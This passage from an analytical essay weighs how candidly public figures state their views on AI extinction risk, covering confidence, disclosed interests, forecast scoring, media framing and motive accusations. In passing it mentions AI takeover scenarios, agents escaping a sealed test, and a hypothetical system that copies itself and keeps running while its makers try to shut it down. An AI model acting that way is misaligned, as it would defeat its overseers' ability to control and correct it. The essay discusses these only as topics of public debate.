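In 2023 he also told the *Financial Times* that the debate was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. That is a real condition, though a loose one. A cat can't prove theorems, but it learns to jump onto a shelf after very few tries. Yudkowsky and Soares imply a condition too, since their claim wouldn't cover AI built with a different method and a far better understanding of how to shape a machine's goals. It isn't obvious how either side would recognise that its condition had been met.

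Marcus and Hubinger do best. Marcus's headline, that AI won't kill all humans by 2030, is as unqualified as Huang's zero, but he gives reasons and shows readers what the other side thinks by reproducing Hubinger's post in full. He also explains what argument he finds missing, and a good version of it ought to change his mind. Even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, he says, someone would still have to show how that leads to "the complete annihilation of the human species", and he has never seen anyone do it well.

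Hubinger gives no upper limit for his estimate of "more than 10%" and doesn't show how he derived it. But he separates his own estimate from what his colleagues believe. He also says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, so a convincing plan should lower his number.

| | Huang | Coxon | LeCun | Yudkowsky and Soares | Marcus | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope stated | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, except for a date | Yes | Yes |
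| Confidence fits the evidence | No | Partly | Too vague to tell | No | Partly | Partly |
| Disagreement disclosed | Only to question motives | No | Only to scorn it | Yes, the book answers opponents | Yes | Partly |
| Interest disclosed | No | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly | Employer only |
| What would change his mind | Not stated | Not stated | Vaguely, in 2023 | Implied | Implied | Implied |

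The marks for interests are the roughest. Yudkowsky and Soares run a non-profit institute that depends on donations from people who share their fears, and Marcus sells newsletter subscriptions to people who enjoy his criticism of AI companies. Both facts are public, but readers have to make the connection themselves.

Skeptics do better than their opponents in several places. Marcus is more open about disagreement than Hubinger, and much more so than Coxon. Huang's forecast can be checked on 1 January 2031, whereas no outcome could disprove Coxon's claim about what "could" happen. No skeptic's claim in this comparison is as strong as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

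Marcus also makes clear that his denial is narrow. In October he warned that AI would lead to deaths and that the White House's reliance on self-regulation wasn't enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Someone who had read only his September headline might have thought he sided with Huang.

### How much credit a failed forecast should cost

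Some people who worry about AI catastrophe now think AI could transform or end the world in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is firmly on the worried side himself, says in *AI #194* that these allies should lose some credibility if the year passes quietly, but only about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others were 99% sure of Clinton.

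The logarithmic scoring rule penalizes forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened. Silver's final forecast gave Clinton about a 71% chance, so he would have lost 0.34 points if she had won, while someone who had said 99% would have lost 0.01. Hubinger would lose about 0.1 points if his estimate of the chance of extinction was exactly 10% and everyone is still here in 2036. That penalty is small, as it should be for someone who said survival was much more likely than extinction.

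The rule is sensible, and it has to protect skeptics too. A person who gave a 5% chance to a disaster that then happened would get a bad score, but he wouldn't have been refuted. Mowshowitz is less generous to skeptics. He writes that people worried about AI have been "shockingly accurate", and that those who would use a quiet 2027 to dismiss all concern are usually acting in bad faith. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on forecasts up to 2025 was barely related to how much they feared extinction. Mowshowitz may be right about the accuracy of some of his friends, but he would ask a skeptic for better evidence than that.

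### Pinker and Alexander

Alexander disagrees with Pinker about intelligence and also objects to how he treats people who fear AI. In September he accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid and deserve to be laughed out of the room. In his open letter, Alexander called Pinker's public writing about AI risk "dishonorable". He admitted that he had proposed a debate so that he could read Pinker's words back to him, ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence and watch him squirm, rather than to find the truth.

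Pinker had already apologised for any unintended offence. He wrote that he admired Alexander and had never publicly disagreed with him or called him paranoid. He stood by the word "preposterous" but said it described scenarios, and that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person."

That distinction is a good one, and Alexander seems to come off worse by it. He called what Pinker wrote "dishonorable", which is unavoidably a judgement of Pinker too, whereas "preposterous" is a judgement of a story about paperclips. But Pinker's denial doesn't fully answer Alexander's complaint, which was about attacks on a whole group, including some that Pinker shared. Pinker could have shared those without ever naming Alexander. If he shared a post mocking the way safety researchers live, he owes readers some explanation of why it bears on AI. Settling this part of the dispute requires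 going through the posts one at a time.

Pinker hasn't always kept to his own distinction. In 2019 Émile Torres, a writer on existential risk, accused him in *Salon* of misrepresenting people he quoted in *Enlightenment Now*, some of whom Torres had contacted. Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) printed his answer. Pinker began by saying that Torres was trying to make a career out of the threat from AI, and that the book endangered that career by dismissing the threat. The biologist who runs the blog thought the complaints about AI were differences of opinion rather than misleading claims. The biologist may have been right, but Torres's career has no bearing on whether Pinker used the quotations fairly.

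Pinker's long reply in November contains a slip about what was forecast for 2027. Pinker writes that Alexander hasn't given dates for extinction, but that *AI 2027* gave 2027, "about six weeks from now", as the likeliest year. A reader would think that Alexander expected everybody to be dead by the end of 2027. In the ending that Pinker quotes a few lines earlier, the killing happens in mid-2030. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the likeliest year for the arrival of AI capable enough to set off such events. Pinker does add that the median forecasts were later.

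Alexander also addresses overconfidence among people who share his fears. In a 2023 essay on why he was less of a doomer than some, he put the risk at about 33% and explained how he differed from Yudkowsky, whose estimate he took to be above 90%. Reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025, he described most people in AI safety, himself included, as uncertain and confused, and he found the book's story of an AI takeover needlessly dramatic.

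Alexander openly disagrees with near-certainty of doom. But his tone is affectionate, and he has not challenged Yudkowsky or Soares to anything like a duel, although their claim goes at least as far beyond the evidence as "preposterous" does. He could reply that he objects to Pinker's mockery of people, not to his confidence. That would be consistent if he objected equally to personal attacks from his own side, but he has made one himself. In his October essay on why the warnings aren't a corporate plot, he mentions in brackets that LeCun "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried". This invites readers to infer that LeCun's business interests explain his stated view, although Alexander argues against making the same inference about Amodei in the rest of the essay.

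Robbins, in her satirical verdict on the two men, points out that they agree AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban. That makes them sound closer than they are, since Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down. Both do want outside oversight of AI companies, but they have spent much of the autumn arguing about whether one of them was rude.

Pinker's better suggestion, made in passing, was that people should bet on predictions they can verify. Extinction is hard to bet on because anyone who bets that it will happen can't collect if they win. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got round this by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Pinker and Alexander could more usefully bet on something smaller, such as whether agents will break out of a properly sealed test by a given date.

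### Defending a man and rejecting his forecast

After Coxon resigned, some people on the political right claimed that he was a plant, sent to frighten lawmakers into restricting AI. He answered, "I'm real and these are my real beliefs." Marcus thought Coxon was wrong about extinction and belonged to a movement that had done great damage, but he defended Coxon against false claims before beginning his own argument. He wrote that people were spreading lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, that nobody had real evidence Coxon was a Democratic operative, and that it was absurd to call him an entry-level employee after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

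Marcus then said that some of Coxon's claims were true, some were speculation, and some lay outside his expertise. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes an earlier comment in which Marcus called Coxon's account exaggerated about timing but "disconcerting (and plausible)" about how people in the labs think. Assessing the claims separately is more useful than accepting or rejecting them all.

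Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, shows how hard it is to clear oneself of such a charge. The *Washington Post* had reported that Coxon didn't work with any organisations to promote his posts before publishing them. Althouse, a blogger, looked for loopholes in "work", "organizations" and "before". The *Post* also wrote that his accusers had "little evidence", which she took to mean that they had some. Perhaps they did, but no denial could satisfy a reader who treats every ordinary word as a possible evasion, and the same method would make Huang or LeCun look just as guilty.

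Marcus is less careful about the movement as a whole. He writes that doomers seem to know "not the slightest thing about how war works", and that investors put in billions more every time doomers scream. The first claim covers thousands of people. The second may get cause and effect wrong, since investors could also see that sales were growing rapidly.

### Which experts the media choose

Philip Ball thinks journalists should have asked harder questions about where the September warnings came from. In Prospect, he finds it odd that a 27-year-old "junior researcher" could set off such a panic, and complains that reporters assumed the people making the technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball adds that critics are ignored or put in a "sceptics box".

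A programme can build up a guest's authority without stating anything false. It introduces him as an AI expert because he trains models, then asks him whether humanity will survive, as though his expertise covered that question too. The next guest studies language or politics, so the programme introduces her as a critic responding to him. Viewers learn from the introductions whom to believe before either guest gives a reason.

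Marcus made a similar complaint in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, writing that the CBS programme had made "essentially zero effort to press him on any of his alleged facts" and that no political interview would be so soft. Skeptics do get invited, though, and Marcus also thanked the same programme for letting him describe AI's output on air as "authoritative bullshit".

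Rich skeptics certainly get press coverage. In the autumn of 2026, Huang was the sole guest in long interviews with CBS and the *New York Times*, and LeCun had one with *Fortune*. Ball's complaint fits Bender much better than it fits Huang or LeCun. The coverage mostly left out people who neither run a company nor give an alarming estimate of the risk, and some of them also worry about extinction.

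Ball applies his own standard unevenly. He spends much of his essay on whether AI is conscious. Hinton does hold a minority view on that subject, but a system needn't be conscious to be dangerous. Ball also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warning against regulations built around "a future fantasy". With that phrase, Stilgoe assumes the answer to the question in dispute, which is what Ball accuses the other side of doing.

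The news site Zeteo tried to be fair by publishing Soares one day and the technology critic Paris Marx the next. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx asks readers to treat the industry's warnings with "some caution", which is milder than his headline. Publishing both is better than running an unchallenged interview. But Soares treats death as nearly certain, Marx writes about greed, and neither essay includes an ordinary researcher who thinks the risk is 5%.

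The editor at Talking Points Memo thinks lab employees' probabilities are like late-night talk in a student dormitory. But he also told critics on the left, his own side, that the claim "they're just trying to scare us" fits too neatly with what they already believed.

### Accusations of motive

Huang told CBS that the warnings made "no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", then said he didn't know what those reasons were. His inference would work only if he had understood and ruled out every honest reason for worrying about AI.

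In the remarks that Hong reports, he offers a more specific theory: "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." He may be partly right. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so a pact among AI companies to slow down might need an exemption. That is a reason to read any exemption closely, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. A company that wanted less scrutiny would also be unlikely to request outside evaluators with free access to its building.

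In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets rules that suit it and keep out competitors. At the time he worked for Meta, which gave its models away and would have suffered from rules against doing so. He now runs a company developing an alternative to large language models, and it benefits if investors believe language models are a dead end.

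Alexander calls all such stories about the labs "clearly false". His best evidence is a 62-page record of a discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei, who didn't yet work in technology, debated the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei told a podcast that he hoped competing companies could be made to cooperate on safety. Amodei can't have invented this fear to raise the value of a company he founded four years later.

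This rules out the theory that Amodei made it all up, but he could be sincere and still now prefer the rules that happen to help his company. Alexander's own essay has an example of how sincere concern and self-interest mix. He quotes a *New Yorker* account of a 2017 presentation in which Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired to advise OpenAI on policy, discussed how to avert an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. A proposal that came out of that meeting could have served either aim.

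In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of principle and the bootleggers because they sold more when the shops were shut. Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay, with worried researchers as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers. He added that anybody who draws a salary or grants for spreading panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. By the same test, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, as Andreessen's does, is probably a bootlegger when he plays down the risk.

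Alexander's test applies to skeptics too. In 2019, years before he had his own company, LeCun was publicly arguing that AI would have no urge to dominate people, so he didn't invent that view to please the company's investors either. But he worked for Facebook at the time, so he was hardly disinterested.

The *Defector* essay points out that, apart from Coxon, people who say AI may kill everyone keep building it, and concludes that their fear can't trouble them very much. Their behaviour is fair evidence of how they act on their beliefs, but they could also think that someone more reckless would build it if they stopped. The essay's claim that alarmed insiders overwhelmingly don't want AI slowed is weaker, because Amodei asked for a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation. The essay also calls the warnings laughable because today's "Autocorrect" won't exterminate anyone, but nobody had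 claimed it would.

### What an interest proves

A person's claim is weaker evidence when he has an interest in making it. If Huang would probably say "0%" whether or not AI were dangerous, because his company sells chips either way, his saying it should barely change a listener's estimate of the risk. It also gives her no reason to worry more, however much money he makes, just as a salesman who would call every car safe gives a buyer no evidence that a particular car is dangerous.

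Statements against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight. Huang told Klein that labs shouldn't release models they can't control, a rule that could cost some of his best customers money. Coxon gave up shares. An Anthropic employee who says his company has no plan for aligning superintelligence may make the company sound important, but he also gives regulators a reason to stop it.

Arguments don't depend on trust in this way. If Huang says nobody can build enough robot-run factories by 2030, an engineer can check that claim without knowing who made it. Motives matter most for claims that listeners have to take on faith, such as a bare probability from an executive.

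In his 2018 paper "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool", Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, warned that companies could spread doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, much as tobacco companies had done with lung cancer. One cigarette company wrote in a 1969 memo that "Doubt is our product." Such a company doesn't need to prove that its product is safe, only to keep the public thinking that scientists are still arguing. Baum saw a great deal of room for this to happen with AI, but judged that skepticism up to then had mostly been honest intellectual debate.

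Unlike in the tobacco case, executives of two of the leading AI companies were warning of the danger in 2026, while their most important supplier was denying it. The tobacco companies' own documents showed that they knew more about the harm than they admitted. No comparable document about Huang or LeCun is known, and without one, the charge that they don't believe what they say is as weak as Huang's charge against the labs.

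In a second paper that year, "Countering Superintelligence Misinformation", Baum argued that it is better to prevent false beliefs than to correct them, because they are hard to correct once they have spread. His suggestions included damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation and warning audiences about it in advance. But it is hard to decide what counts as misinformation, because nobody can yet show that "the risk is 0.1%" is false. Punishing people for low forecasts would mostly discourage honest skeptics from speaking.

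Claims about evidence are a better target for criticism. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute in Seattle, published an article whose headline said that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He had asked leading researchers only when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, about two-thirds said in more than 25 years and a quarter said never. Those who expected it to arrive might still have thought it would be deadly. The headline deserved a correction whatever the true risk is, and so does any headline that presents the AI Impacts results as a forecast of extinction alone.

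### An honest dismissal

Jerry Kaplan came close to meeting the standard when he told Mounk that he couldn't rule out extinction by AI but ranked it far below biological and nuclear war. But he gave no date, and his comparison with aliens landing doesn't make clear what he would count as evidence.

A chip executive who thinks the fear is badly overblown could say this:

> I think the chance that AI wipes out humanity by the end of 2030 is about one in a thousand. People still run the power stations, the mines and the factories, and four years isn't long enough to change that. For the rest of the century I'd guess about 1%, but I'm much less sure of that figure. Plenty of serious people disagree. In the last big survey, about half of the AI researchers who replied gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something about as bad. I think they credit software with power it doesn't have. I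 also sell the chips that AI runs on, so I'd rather be judged on my reasons than taken at my word. If independent testers found a system that could copy itself, pay its own way and keep running while its makers tried to shut it down, I'd raise my estimate to 5% and want development to slow. Until then, I'd rather spend the money on security.

He still thinks the doomers are wrong and opposes a slowdown. But his figure for 2030 allows for his argument about factories being wrong, and he labels the 1% as a guess, so he could be mistaken about all of it without having misled anybody.

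This takes about a minute to say, and he may get ten seconds on television. In that time he could say, "Very unlikely by 2030, in my view, but many experts disagree, and I do sell the chips." If the interviewer then asks what would change his mind, he has an answer ready.
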